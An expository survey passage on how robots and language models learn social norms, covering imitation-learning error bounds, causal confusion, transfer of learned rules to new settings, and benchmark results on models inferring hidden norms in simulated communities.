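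Watching more human diners cannot show whether a robot should queue in the canteen. The norm could be that everyone must queue, or that only people must queue and robots should wait at the side. Both hypotheses predict the same behaviour from every human diner, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 for each observation. Reweighting the observations cannot help either, because the recording contains no robots to give more weight to.

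The robot needs evidence about how people want robots to behave, which could come from recordings of other robots, people's reactions to its own conduct, or their answers to its questions. Each source has its own difficulties. People may react to a robot's first appearance with surprise rather than disapproval, and a rule for a small delivery cart may not suit a machine as tall as a person. On its first day, the robot depends on its designers' assumptions about its role. The starting norms that Malle and colleagues recommend would therefore have to fit that role and the particular community. In the canteen, that would mean asking the kitchen staff, before the robot collects its first meal, whether it may come behind the counter.

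## Applying a learned norm in situations the demonstrations did not cover

Suppose the kitchen staff have told the robot that it may collect meals at the kitchen door but must otherwise stay in front of the counter, as the diners do. Although the robot now knows the norms and works among the people it learned them from, it will still meet situations that nobody demonstrated. Some arise when the furniture is rearranged or the canteen moves to another floor, and others from the robot's own mistakes, which can take it to places where no diner has ever been.

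### How one mistake leads to another

Suppose the robot has learned to carry trays to the rack by imitating recorded diners. It chooses a movement ten times a second, and at one of these steps it steers slightly too close to the counter. No recorded diner walked there, so the policy has no example of how to get back and is more likely to make another mistake at the next step. The robot may soon end up behind the counter, with no example of how to leave, because the diners followed the norm and never went there.

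In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proved an upper limit on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost over T steps, π* is the demonstrator's policy and π is the learner's. The cost of each step lies between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the demonstrator in the situations the demonstrator encounters. With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the learner's expected cost can exceed the demonstrator's by up to 100² × 0.001 = 10. If each step behind the counter costs 1, that is an average of up to ten such steps per trip.

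The limit contains T squared because there are T opportunities for a first mistake, and each mistake can cause more mistakes at every step that follows. This is a worst case, but some problems come fairly close to it. In an example that Ross and colleagues take from Kääriäinen, a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. It trains with the correct previous item but later must use its own predictions. With the same error rate and length, it can make 4.7 mistakes on average.

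The limit is much lower if the learner makes few errors in the situations that it gets into itself. In that case,

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own situations, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, the extra cost is at most 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

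To achieve a low error rate in these situations, Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain the policy and repeat from step 2.

The contrast between 10 and 0.1 depends on several conditions. An error rate of 0.001 may be harder to reach in the learner's own situations, and DAgger can reach it only if some policy fits the expert's answers that well. The expert also has to answer questions over many rounds. The value of u is 1 only if a mistake does little lasting harm. If returning to the usual route takes five steps that each cost 1, the limit rises to about 0.5. If the robot rolls into a lift and the doors close, it may be unable to recover. In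 that case u can be as large as T, which brings the limit back to 10. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) similarly proves that, in the worst case, asking an expert cannot improve on plain imitation.

Another drawback of DAgger in the canteen is that the robot has to break the norm while it is still learning, because it must go behind the counter before a cook can tell it how to leave.

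### Learning the wrong cue

A policy can also fail in a new situation because it relies on a cue that merely accompanied the one that mattered in the demonstrations. This is called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a neural network that learns to drive from images of the windscreen and dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driver's actions well, but fails on the road because the light comes on only after the car has started to brake. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard covered has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and it drives better despite having less information.

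In the canteen, diners push back their chairs just before they return their trays. Finishing a meal predicts this less precisely, because many people stay to talk. An imitator may therefore learn to return a tray when a chair moves. The robot has no chair, and the employee on crutches often stays seated after lunch, so no chair moves and the robot leaves the tray on the table.

Testing the robot on further recordings of diners would not reveal the problem, because the chairs move in those recordings too. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which two networks learned to drive in a realistic video game. The network that also received the car's past positions predicted unseen demonstrations better, but when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other network did, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions. The past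 positions probably made it easy to predict the driver's next action without using the view of the road.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with a common form of this problem, in which the learner copies the previous action. People's movements change little from one tenth of a second to the next, so predicting that they will repeat their last action is nearly always correct. A robot that has learned to repeat its last action may stop to let someone pass and then keep waiting after the person has gone.

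De Haan and colleagues propose to find by experiment which cues the demonstrator responds to. With n cues, there are 2ⁿ possible sets, or 1,024 for ten cues. They train one network to imitate the demonstrator with different sets of cues hidden, which in effect produces a policy for each set. Then they ask an expert about situations where these policies disagree most. In the canteen, they could ask what to do when the plate is empty but the chair has not moved. This method needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger. They can also work without an expert by trying out the policies and favouring those that earn the most reward, but there is no such reward to measure in the canteen.

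A third option is to change the conditions before a demonstration begins. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses such changes to identify misleading cues without asking an expert or measuring rewards. In the canteen, an experimenter could move some of the chairs back beforehand and see whether this changes when people return their trays. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a cue that the demonstrator uses. They applied it to two simple control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, so its usefulness for social behaviour is unknown.

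### What a robot can reuse in a new room

In the earlier example, where the canteen moves to a floor with a conveyor belt instead of a tray rack, the form in which the robot stored the norm determines how much it can reuse.

| Stored form | What the robot can reuse | What it needs from the new room |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Responses to familiar situations | Situations that resemble the recorded ones, and actions that have the same effects |
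| Reward function | The value of outcomes, such as a returned tray | A way to recognise these outcomes, and a model of what its actions do there |
| Constraint | The ban on an area or action | A way to recognise what is off limits, a model of what its actions do there, and a separate goal |
| Temporal rule | Requirements about which events happen and in what order | A way to detect these events, and a model of what its actions do there |

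A policy is the least flexible way to represent a learned norm. Liu and colleagues note that policies are particularly difficult to transfer to an environment where actions have different effects. They expect constraints to generalise across environments, which is plausible for a ban on entering "the area behind the counter" but not for a ban on entering certain map coordinates. A robot that learned from people pushing heavy trolleys would also keep the extra distance they left when it approached a counter in a new environment.

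A reward function lets the robot plan a new route, provided the function rewards the right outcome. If the learned function rewards having trays beside the kitchen door, the robot will carry its tray past the conveyor belt to look for that door. Causal confusion can therefore affect learned rewards as well as policies.

A reward learned from a few demonstrations has gaps even in a single kind of place. In *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025) taught a simulated robot to deal with a person coming the other way through a narrow passage. They had 15 demonstrations with seven start and goal positions, and considered this too few because many situations remained unseen. They generated extra paths from random starting points near the original ones. These paths created false peaks in the reward where the robot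 could get stuck, so the researchers also trained the network to smooth out differences between neighbouring points.

Temporal rules can avoid any reference to a particular place. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, infer rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G (always), F (now or later) and U (until) to ordinary logic. In this notation, the tray norm could be

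G(meal finished → F tray returned)

This rule mentions neither a rack nor a route, so it applies unchanged to the conveyor belt. The algorithm searches for short rules that the demonstrators follow much more closely than random behaviour would. It measures a violation by how many time steps one would have to delete from a sequence of events for the rest to comply.

In one test, a simulated robot followed the rule "keep vacuuming until the room is clean", with breaks to recharge. In all 20 runs, the search missed this rule and instead found "the room is always clean" and "the room will always be clean sooner or later". Kasenberg and Scheutz consider such rules arguably better because they are simpler and lead to the same behaviour. But in a room with a mop, the simpler rules would allow mopping, while the original one would still require vacuuming. An explicit rule can therefore be ambiguous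 in a new situation too, although a person can at least read it and notice the difference.

The search was also slow, taking about nine hours on one version of the test in an environment with only 77 states. It assumed that the robot knew the effects of its actions and could tell which conditions were true in each state. Chou, Ozay and Berenson later applied temporal rules to more complex machines, a seven-joint robot arm and a quadcopter, in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020). Their method learns some details of the conditions along with the rule.

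Temporal rules can also capture norms that depend on the past. In a simulation from *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018), a care robot has to help a person from the moment they consent until they withdraw consent. The person signals only occasionally, so the robot has to remember the last signal. The researchers gave an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm 30 correct demonstrations in each of 500 trials. In every trial, the resulting robot made the wrong choice in 30% to 70% of steps.

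The design of the test partly explains this failure. The learned reward depended only on the current state, and under such a reward the same action is generally best in every state of this simulation. The robot could therefore only help all the time or not at all. However, the state did include whether the robot had just helped, so a reward for repeating the last action until a new signal arrived would have produced the right behaviour.

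Kasenberg and colleagues also argue, independently of this test, that other norms may depend on events further in the past. Designers who knew which events the robot should remember would practically know the norm already, whereas a method that infers temporal rules can work out which part of the past matters. But the researchers did not show that their method could learn the consent rule, and they expected that learning it would take a long time. The method also needs designers to define conditions such as "consent given" in advance.

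In the new canteen, the robot has to recognise when a meal is finished and what counts as returning a tray. It may also need to know the purpose of the rule. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that a rigid interpretation of a norm often misses its spirit. For example, if the conveyor belt breaks down, the robot could follow the letter of the rule by leaving its tray on the stopped belt. Diners who understand that the kitchen needs the trays would find another way to return them.

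### Robots among pedestrians

Research on social robot navigation, in which robots must move among people in an acceptable way, offers some evidence of how well learned behaviour transfers to new places. *ACME* (Marpally, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 earlier datasets of pedestrians' paths, of which 17 each cover only one country and one covers two. Many studies of pedestrian movement still rely mainly on two small datasets recorded mostly outdoors. Existing datasets also leave out some groups of people and lack variety in robot types, the ways robots and people interact, and difficult situations.

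Marpally and colleagues' dataset contains 29 hours of recordings from human-controlled robots at eight sites in five countries. The teams looked for blind corners, intersections and narrow corridors, and chose times when they expected to meet the most people. This makes difficult encounters less scarce in the dataset, but it also means the dataset doesn't show how often they occur in daily life. Seven of the sites are university campuses and the eighth is a science museum, so a robot that learned from this dataset would still face many unfamiliar situations in a care home.

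Real examples are also scarce for judging a robot's behaviour. In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) trained a model on people's ratings to score robots' journeys. Only 182 of the 4,427 journeys they collected were real, and the rest were simulated.

Internet videos cover many more places. In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) turned 44 walking-tour videos into simulated environments in which a robot moves among the recorded pedestrians. They trained a policy on videos from 12 cities and tested it on videos from 17 others. The policy reached its goal in 92.6% of the test episodes and hit a pedestrian in 3.7%. In a separate simulator with different surroundings and pedestrians, it succeeded in 81.2% of cases, compared with 75.0%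 for the best competing method. A real robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, although with so few trials the true rate could be between about 76% and 99%.

The robot learned by trial and error, so these results do not show that imitation transfers well. It received rewards for approaching its goal and penalties for collisions, while the path of the person who filmed the video mainly determined its start and goal. Wang and colleagues also tried training the policy to imitate that person first, but this made the final result slightly worse. Trial and error exposes a robot to the consequences of its own mistakes, which recordings of competent walkers cannot do.

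Even 34 hours of training video left gaps in coverage. In the test episodes, the videos provided measurements for only 21% of the map around the robot, and the simulator treated the rest as free space. About 15% of the robot's route crossed ground missing from the video, compared with 11% for the person filming. The researchers then trained a more cautious version that could distinguish unrecorded areas and was penalized for entering them. The share of its route on unrecorded ground was 12.7%, compared with 14.4% for a version with the same amount of training, but its success rate was also lower, at 87.4% compared with 91.4%.

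Other recent tests on real robots had mixed results. In *SocialNav* (2025), a four-legged robot had to reach goals at a street crossing, an office park and a shopping mall, with 20 trials at each. Its success rate was 85%, compared with 50% and 62.5% for two earlier models. In a separate comparison, adding simulated examples of how to recover from mistakes to the training data raised the success rate by 5.5 percentage points, as one would expect if errors compound. In *SONG* (2026), extra training in simulated scenes helped a real robot deal with one or two people walking towards it, but its overall performance remained limited.

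Most of these figures measure whether a robot arrives, which is only part of following a norm. *SocialNav* also measured social compliance. Adding paths from internet videos improved its two compliance scores by 4.9 and 7.9 points, while adding data for teaching reasoning about social situations improved them by 8.4 and 10.2. In Wang and colleagues' video tests, a robot succeeds if it comes within 30 centimetres of the goal in time and without a collision. They also report that the robot spent an average of only 0.24 seconds per episode within 1.2 metres of a pedestrian. But the recorded pedestrians cannot react to the robot, so a robot that cut into a queue without touching anyone would still count as successful.

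## Entering a community whose norms are unfamiliar

In the hospital that borrows the canteen robot, only cleaners may handle trays, but the robot arrives with plenty of evidence that diners should return them. Suppose it watched 200 diners in the canteen, and 180 returned their trays. With the rates assumed earlier, each returned tray multiplied the odds of a norm of returning trays by 2.25, and each abandoned tray divided them by 6. If the robot adds the hospital's diners to the same tally, it has to see about 60 abandoned trays in a row before the odds fall back to even. If it had watched 400 canteen diners at the same return rate, it would need about 120.

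A robot that treats the canteen only as a hint about other workplaces learns much faster. If it assumes that four workplaces in five have a tray norm, it starts at the hospital with a belief of 0.8 that the norm holds there, and two abandoned trays lower this to 0.1. But it must first notice that it has entered a different community, and it needs some idea of how much norms vary between communities, which recordings from a single canteen cannot provide. The robot can also learn only from the abandoned trays that the canteen's obligation is absent. People would leave their trays if nobody cared who moved them, but also if only cleaners were allowed to, and the robot may not find out which is true until it picks one up.

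Li and colleagues define normative competence as the ability to infer from interaction which conduct a community enforces, and to act on it. A competent newcomer detects sanctions, works out which behaviour provoked them, and adjusts both its own conduct and how it sanctions others. Two recent tests measure how well language models do this, although neither involves sanctioning others.

### Why the tests use silly rules

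Large language models are trained on vast amounts of text, which probably includes advice about trays, queues and table manners. If a model behaves well in a simulated canteen, it may have learned the norm from demonstrations or from its training text. Researchers can separate the two explanations by inventing rules that no text contains.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) introduced the term "silly rules" for norms that don't directly affect anyone's welfare. Important rules, by contrast, include those that prohibit harm or govern how people share resources. Silly rules are also common outside the laboratory. Wynn and colleagues mention dress codes and greeting rituals, which communities enforce even though breaking them causes no material harm.

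Groups may keep such rules because they make enforcement easier to observe. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) describes an earlier simulation in which a shock lowered members' confidence that their group could enforce its important rules. Groups with silly rules retained their members better, as long as the rules placed little burden on them. With more rules, members have more chances to see whether anyone still enforces them.

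Suppose hospital staff break an important hygiene rule in front of the robot once a month, but hang a mug on the wrong hook every day. After a week, the robot has learned from the misplaced mugs whether people there object to violations and how they show it. This only partly eases the scarcity of sanctions described earlier, because the mugs provide no information about what the hygiene rule requires.

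### Fifty hidden norms

Li and colleagues' NormGym is a grid world in which a newcomer joins five to nine other agents in a café, a bank, a library or one of seven other floor plans. The newcomer has two errands, such as taking a seat and then leaving. One of 50 hidden norms applies to everyone. The norms belong to four families:

- Access norms (12) restrict where agents may go. For example, everyone must leave through the bottom door.
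- Procedure norms (11) restrict how or when agents may move, for example only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination norms (16) prescribe the shape of a queue, such as one step to the right of the counter and then straight back.
- Allocation norms (11) govern shared resources. For example, at most two agents may be in a marked zone, or the colour of an agent's shirt determines its exit.

When an agent breaks the norm, a red cross marks the agent for one step. Scripted planners control the other agents, one of which ignores the norm, so the newcomer can usually observe violations as well as compliance.

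For 200 steps, the newcomer runs its errands, watches the others and keeps a written statement of what it believes the norm is. Li and colleagues then freeze this statement and conduct six new episodes under the same norm, three in the familiar café and three in a floor plan the newcomer has not seen. They arrange each episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm. An episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer completes both errands without violating the norm.

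The table shows joint success in percent. The columns for the four families refer to the familiar layout.

| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, familiar layout | All, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
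| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| People, best result for each of 25 norms | 100 | 100 | 88 | 67 | 88 | 88 |

Four smaller models with openly available weights reached at most 3.3% in the familiar layout. The errands themselves were easy for the strongest model, Opus 5, which had 95.7% task success when violations did not count. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success more than doubled with knowledge of the norm, so most of its failures came from not finding the norm rather than being unable to follow it.

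New floor plans reduced success only slightly overall. Opus 5 succeeded in 77 of 150 episodes with new floor plans, compared with 83 of 150 in the café. The drop was larger for norms about places. GPT-5.6 Sol's success with access norms fell from 69.4% to 44.4%, while its success with procedure norms, which often concern only timing, rose from 45.5% to 57.6%. Each of these percentages is based on fewer than 40 episodes, so chance may explain part of the difference.

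The models scored below the human result, which reflects people's best attempt at each norm rather than their average ability. Fifty people each tried two norms, which makes about four attempts for each of the 25 norms, and Li and colleagues report the best one to check that people could solve the tasks at all. If all norms were equally hard and attempts were independent, people who succeeded 41% of the time would reach 88% on this measure, because 1 − 0.59⁴ is about 0.88. The experiment therefore does not show whether an average person would do better than Opus 5.

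Practice with penalties alone worked badly. Li and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network from scratch by trial and error, with a separate network for each norm and a million steps of experience, 5,000 times as many as the language models had. Joint success in the café was 8.0% for one kind and 12.7% for the other. The penalty for a violation was twice the reward for completing an errand, and the networks waited on more than half of their steps. In about a fifth of the test episodes, they only waited. Without penalties, the networks completed nearly all their errands in the café but broke the norm in most episodes.

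### Which evidence changes a model's belief

Li and colleagues tracked what the language models learned by having GPT-5.6 Sol grade every written belief from 1 to 7 for its agreement with the true norm. Human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample of these grades and disagreed with about 14%. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then stayed roughly level, short of the correct norm. The newcomers kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions after that point, so they were still getting evidence about it.

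Beliefs improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents complied. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to stay more than six squares away from anyone outside their own group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 moves that would have broken this rule, and none drew a sanction. Every violation in this environment produces a red cross, so one such move was enough to refute the rule. The model still kept its belief until it received a sanction itself at step 96.

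The format of the evidence may explain part of this pattern. According to Li and colleagues, the prompts include text indicating when the model itself has been sanctioned, and its memory records this for each step. Other agents' sanctions appear as marks in the picture. A model that reads text more reliably than images would learn more from its own violations than from others', even if it weighted both equally. Neither format marks compliance, so the model has to notice that something did not happen.

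The final beliefs also contained many rules that did not exist. Opus 5 often listed four or more rules, of which 43% were spurious and another 29% repeated instructions about the task. In one case, it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a compulsory exit route and several areas to avoid. The newcomer in Oldenburg and Tan's simulation made a similar error, adopting more false norms than true ones. Such errors lower joint success only if they stop the newcomer from finishing its errands. In the hospital, a robot that made the same error might follow the tray rule perfectly but needlessly avoid many of the corridors.

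### Training on other norms

A model that sees many communities during training might learn how to work out a norm in a new one. Li and colleagues tested this with a small Qwen model of about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Depending on the exercise, the model had to pick the true norm from a list after reading the history of an episode, choose a permissible action, or judge whether another agent's move broke the norm.

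The model improved at the exercises, even for norms it had not trained on. For example, its accuracy in judging other agents' moves rose from 53.4% to 79.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Much less of this improvement carried over to the full test. Joint success rose from 0.0% to 13.7% when training combined choosing actions with judging moves, and to no more than 3.9% with any single exercise. The 13.7% is seven successes in 51 episodes, three for each of 17 norms.

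Even after training, the model barely changed its beliefs in response to other agents' behaviour. The exercises never required it to update them over time, because each presented a single moment with the history already written out. The held-out norms were also close relatives of the training norms, such as a different door or another queue shape, so the seven successes don't show that the model can learn unrelated norms. Larger models might benefit more, but Li and colleagues trained only this one.

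### When the only sanction is silence

Wynn and colleagues placed a newcomer, the small language model Gemma 3 4B, in a group with two other language models to answer difficult exam questions. The other two share their answers and reasoning with each other, but share them with the newcomer only if its message obeys a hidden norm. Otherwise they reply "No response." The newcomer answers more accurately when it can see the group's reasoning, so it benefits from learning the norm.

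The 48 norms are odd but harmless rules about style. Some require a smiley face, a certain symbol or fewer than 30 words. Others require an invented word, such as "gramblix" at the start of every message or "drendal" in place of "and". The newcomer goes through 50 questions, with several rounds of discussion for each. It mostly observes at first and participates more often as the series continues.

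In the simplest version, the newcomer received a record of its last ten discussions along with each question. It largely failed to follow the norms, even when Wynn and colleagues replaced the small model with a version of the much stronger Claude Sonnet. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. The newcomer's instructions were to re-establish the conversation if others would not engage, with no mention that the group might have a norm.

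Wynn and colleagues then added a separate component, which they call a normative module, to rewrite the newcomer's messages before it sends them. They compared four designs:

- Direct Edit shows a language model earlier conversations and asks it to make the new message consistent with them.
- Infer + Edit first asks for a description of the norm, then applies it to the message.
- Contrastive compares messages that follow the norm with messages that the group refused to answer.
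- Theory of Mind estimates what each of the other agents believes about the norm and combines these estimates.

All of the designs raised compliance in at least some conditions, but how much depended heavily on the model inside the module. Messages complied 68.5% of the time on average with Gemma 4 31B, compared with about 35% for Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano. Direct Edit had the highest average compliance of any design, at 61.4%. It is also the closest to plain imitation, since it never states a rule and its instructions never mention norms. Copying works well when everyone else in the group complies, as they always did here.

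These rates depend on both recognising the norm and writing text that satisfies it. The average rate was 60.8% for norms that require one small insertion, such as a symbol, but only 17.2% for norms that require an exact count, such as using the word "true" exactly twice. A model may understand such a norm and still miscount. Other differences are harder to explain this way. With one combination of model and module, 62% of messages complied with the norm to begin with "gramblix", but only 1.6% with the norm to begin with "zorbax". The two rules have the same form, so Wynn and colleagues suspect that details such as how the model splits up words, or which examples it happened to see, can matter as much as a norm's complexity.

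### Copying habits along with norms

In a further experiment, individual members of the group had personal habits that nobody enforced. For instance, the norm might require a smiley face, while one member also writes in lower case and another uses exclamation marks everywhere. A newcomer should adopt only the smiley face. Wynn and colleagues measured over-imitation, psychologists' term for copying unnecessary actions, by how often the newcomer's messages included any of the personal habits.

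The combinations of model and module that followed the norm best also copied the most habits, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. Modules that compared successful and refused messages copied somewhat less but did not solve the problem. In one example, the norm required a lightning-bolt symbol, but the module's description also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

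A newcomer that copies everything also gets no evidence about which features the group requires. Messages with all four features always get an answer, whether the group requires one of them or all four, so the likelihood ratio between these explanations is 1. If the newcomer knew that exactly one feature was required, it could find it with two messages. The first would include two of the four features, and a reply or refusal would show whether the required feature was among them. The second would include one of the two remaining candidates. This experiment would lead to at most two refusals in this setting, but it could do more harm in a hospital.

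Over-imitation can be sensible when a learner does not know why people do something. Wynn and colleagues cite research finding that children often copy unnecessary actions because they take those actions to be norms. The children copied fewer of them when copying had a drawback.

To see whether language models would do the same, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet or arguing in twelve numbered steps. Both the newcomer and its module were told about the limit. Norm-following and accuracy fell steeply in nearly every condition, by more than half for Gemma 4 31B, the best model in the earlier tests.

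Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying until they had no room left for the norm or the answer. They infer this from the drop in performance. The drop was largest for the combinations that had copied the most before, which supports their explanation. But long habits could also have drawn attention away from a small symbol, even in messages that did not copy them. Counting the habits in the shortened messages would show which effect was larger.

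### Why the two tests seem to disagree

Li and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about irrelevant behaviour. They retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms it had solved perfectly, this time giving all the other agents an extra habit that was never sanctioned. The agents all used the same exit for procedure norms and paused after every move for access and allocation norms. GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded in every episode for six of the eight norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. Its performance fell on the other two, which both prohibited the use of a certain door. In one of these cases, it interpreted the pauses as a rule about queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door.

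The tests differ in several ways that could account for the contrast.

| | NormGym | Reading the Room |
|---|---|---|
| Model that infers the norm | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mainly smaller models, inside a module |
| Who has the irrelevant habit | All the other agents | Individual agents |
| Sanction | A red cross at the moment of the violation | No reply to the whole message |
| Other agents' violations | Visible | None |
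| What the researchers measure | Success, and the stated norm | How often the newcomer copies a habit |

The difference in sanctions is probably important. In NormGym, a red cross appears at the moment of the offending move, so there are few possible causes. In Wynn and colleagues' group, a refusal applies to a whole message, and the cause could be the missing symbol, the missing invented word or many other things the message lacks. NormGym also lets the newcomer see someone else break the norm, whereas only the newcomer breaks it in Wynn and colleagues' group.

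The effect of model choice is harder to judge. GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger than the models used in the modules, so it may be better at ignoring irrelevant habits. But in Wynn and colleagues' experiment, the combinations that followed norms better also copied more, so greater ability does not necessarily make a system more selective.

The choice of norms favours NormGym. Li and colleagues did not test the norms that GPT-5.6 Sol solved only sometimes, and the eight norms they tested included no queues, the family the model had the most trouble with. If a model solves a norm perfectly, the evidence for that norm was easy to interpret, and a distracting habit is likely to do more harm where the model was already unsure.

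A newcomer can also achieve joint success while copying irrelevant habits. For example, one that pauses after every move can still obey a rule about doors and finish its errands within the time limit. In the procedure tests, copying would have conflicted with the errand, because the newcomer's instructions specified its exit. If Wynn and colleagues had counted only messages that contained the required symbol, a newcomer that copied every habit could have looked equally competent. The many spurious rules in NormGym's final beliefs suggest that stronger models also add irrelevant patterns to a norm, even if they seldom mistake one for the norm.

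Both communities are easier to understand than a hospital ward. Their norms stay fixed, and their members follow instructions that allow no disagreement or exceptions. In NormGym, every violation also draws an immediate and visible sanction, whereas the canteen robot might record one sanction in 500 lunches. The newcomer in these tests also has not previously learned a conflicting norm for the same situation, which was the robot's original difficulty.

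### How people adapt when a norm changes

*Learning how to behave* (Hertz, 2021) studied 276 people moving between groups that behaved differently. Each participant played an online game in which four players collected stars on a grid and could give up a move to "zap" another player. Depending on the version, a zap either removed its target from the game for three turns or gave the target a small bonus. The other three players were programs that either zapped regularly or never did. After 70 turns, the participant met three new players with the opposite behaviour.

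In the first half, people adapted to the behaviour around them. In the second half, they adapted again in three of the four possible transitions. The exception was the move from a harmful group to a peaceful one, where people who had got used to harmful zaps kept using them.

To explain this, Hertz fitted a simple learning rule to the participants' decisions:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (observation − old estimate)

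The estimate is the probability that a given player will zap, and each observation is 1 for a zap or 0 for a missed opportunity. In the harmful version, the average learning rate was 0.41 for zaps and 0.12 for missed opportunities. At these rates, it takes six missed opportunities to halve the estimate, while two zaps close more than half the gap between the estimate and 1. In the version with bonuses, the rate for missed opportunities was 0.30, so two missed opportunities would halve the estimate.

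People also generalised from one player's behaviour to the other players, and did so more readily for harmful zaps and withheld bonuses than for kind behaviour. A new group that merely refrains from harm is therefore weak evidence against an old belief that everyone is hostile. Like the language models in NormGym, people learned less when nothing happened, but they still learned something.

The game tests only descriptive norms, because nobody demanded that players zap or refrain from zapping. The programs in each group also behaved alike. Participants received the same pay however they played, so habits with real consequences may be harder or easier to change.

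Other research suggests that people learn norms effectively from seeing others comply. *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms* reports experiments in which participants watched animations where some members of a group behaved in the same way. Participants' belief in a norm rose with the number or proportion of members who did so, in line with Bayes' rule, and they could still infer a norm when a few members deviated. In NormGym, evidence of compliance barely affected the models' beliefs.

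A newcomer to the hospital also has to learn how its staff respond to violations. Researchers call the rules for these responses metanorms. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) asked 314 adults in Quebec how they would react to 17 violations, such as swearing at a daycare centre. The participants then saw how other people had responded to 22 different violations. The researchers had selected these responses so that 15 of the 22 were one type, either gossip, avoidance or a critical remark.

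When participants considered the original 17 violations again, they more often chose the type they had mostly seen. They had therefore picked up a general pattern and applied it to cases nobody had demonstrated. Participants only said what they would do, and 293 of them were women, so the result may not hold for actual behaviour or for other groups.

Before they saw anyone else's answers, the participants chose to do nothing in 73% of cases and to make a critical remark in only 10%. By contrast, Désilets and colleagues cite research in which people in 26 of 57 countries considered verbal confrontation the most appropriate response. A robot that moves between such places has to revise its estimate of how often a violation draws a visible reaction, the quantity c in the method of Cranefield and colleagues. Each violation without a reaction multiplies the odds of a norm by 1 − c. Suppose half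 of all violations drew a reaction in the robot's old workplace, but only one in ten does in the new one. After ten violations without a reaction, a robot that still uses the old value has divided the odds of a norm by about 1,000 instead of about three.

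## Text and language models as a substitute for demonstrations

A robot that starts work in an unfamiliar canteen can draw on text as well as on what it sees there. People write about norms far more often than a robot can watch anyone apply them. Etiquette guides, staff handbooks, novels and complaints on internet forums describe how to behave at table or in a queue, and a program can process millions of such texts before the robot starts work. Text can therefore supply a prior, which the robot updates as it observes people.

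*Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) proposes a prior learned from stories because demonstrations are slow to collect, often do not carry over to other situations, and are a poor way to show what not to do. Text helps most with this last problem. A sign that reads "staff only behind the counter" states a rule that a learner could only guess at from watching hundreds of diners walk around the counter.

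### Goofus and Gallant

Ordinary stories are hard to use as training data because they rarely label conduct as right or wrong, and their writers often assume that readers already know the norms. Frazier and colleagues addressed this problem by using *Goofus & Gallant*, a long-running comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. The strip shows two boys in everyday situations. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the character's name serves as the label.

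The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the names with pronouns. They trained several classifiers on half of the sentences and tested them on the other half. The best was based on BERT, a language model already trained on general text. It labelled 90.8% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 61.4% before training on the strip. Twenty people given the same task matched the strip's labels 81.8% of the time, but unlike the classifiers, they had not first seen about 700 labelled examples.

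Frazier and colleagues checked whether the classifiers had learned more than the patterns of one comic by testing them on plot ideas from *Plotto*, a 1920s writers' handbook, and on summaries of science fiction stories. Crowd workers labelled these sentences, and the researchers kept only those on which the workers largely agreed. The first column of figures below is derived from the paper's reported precision and recall.

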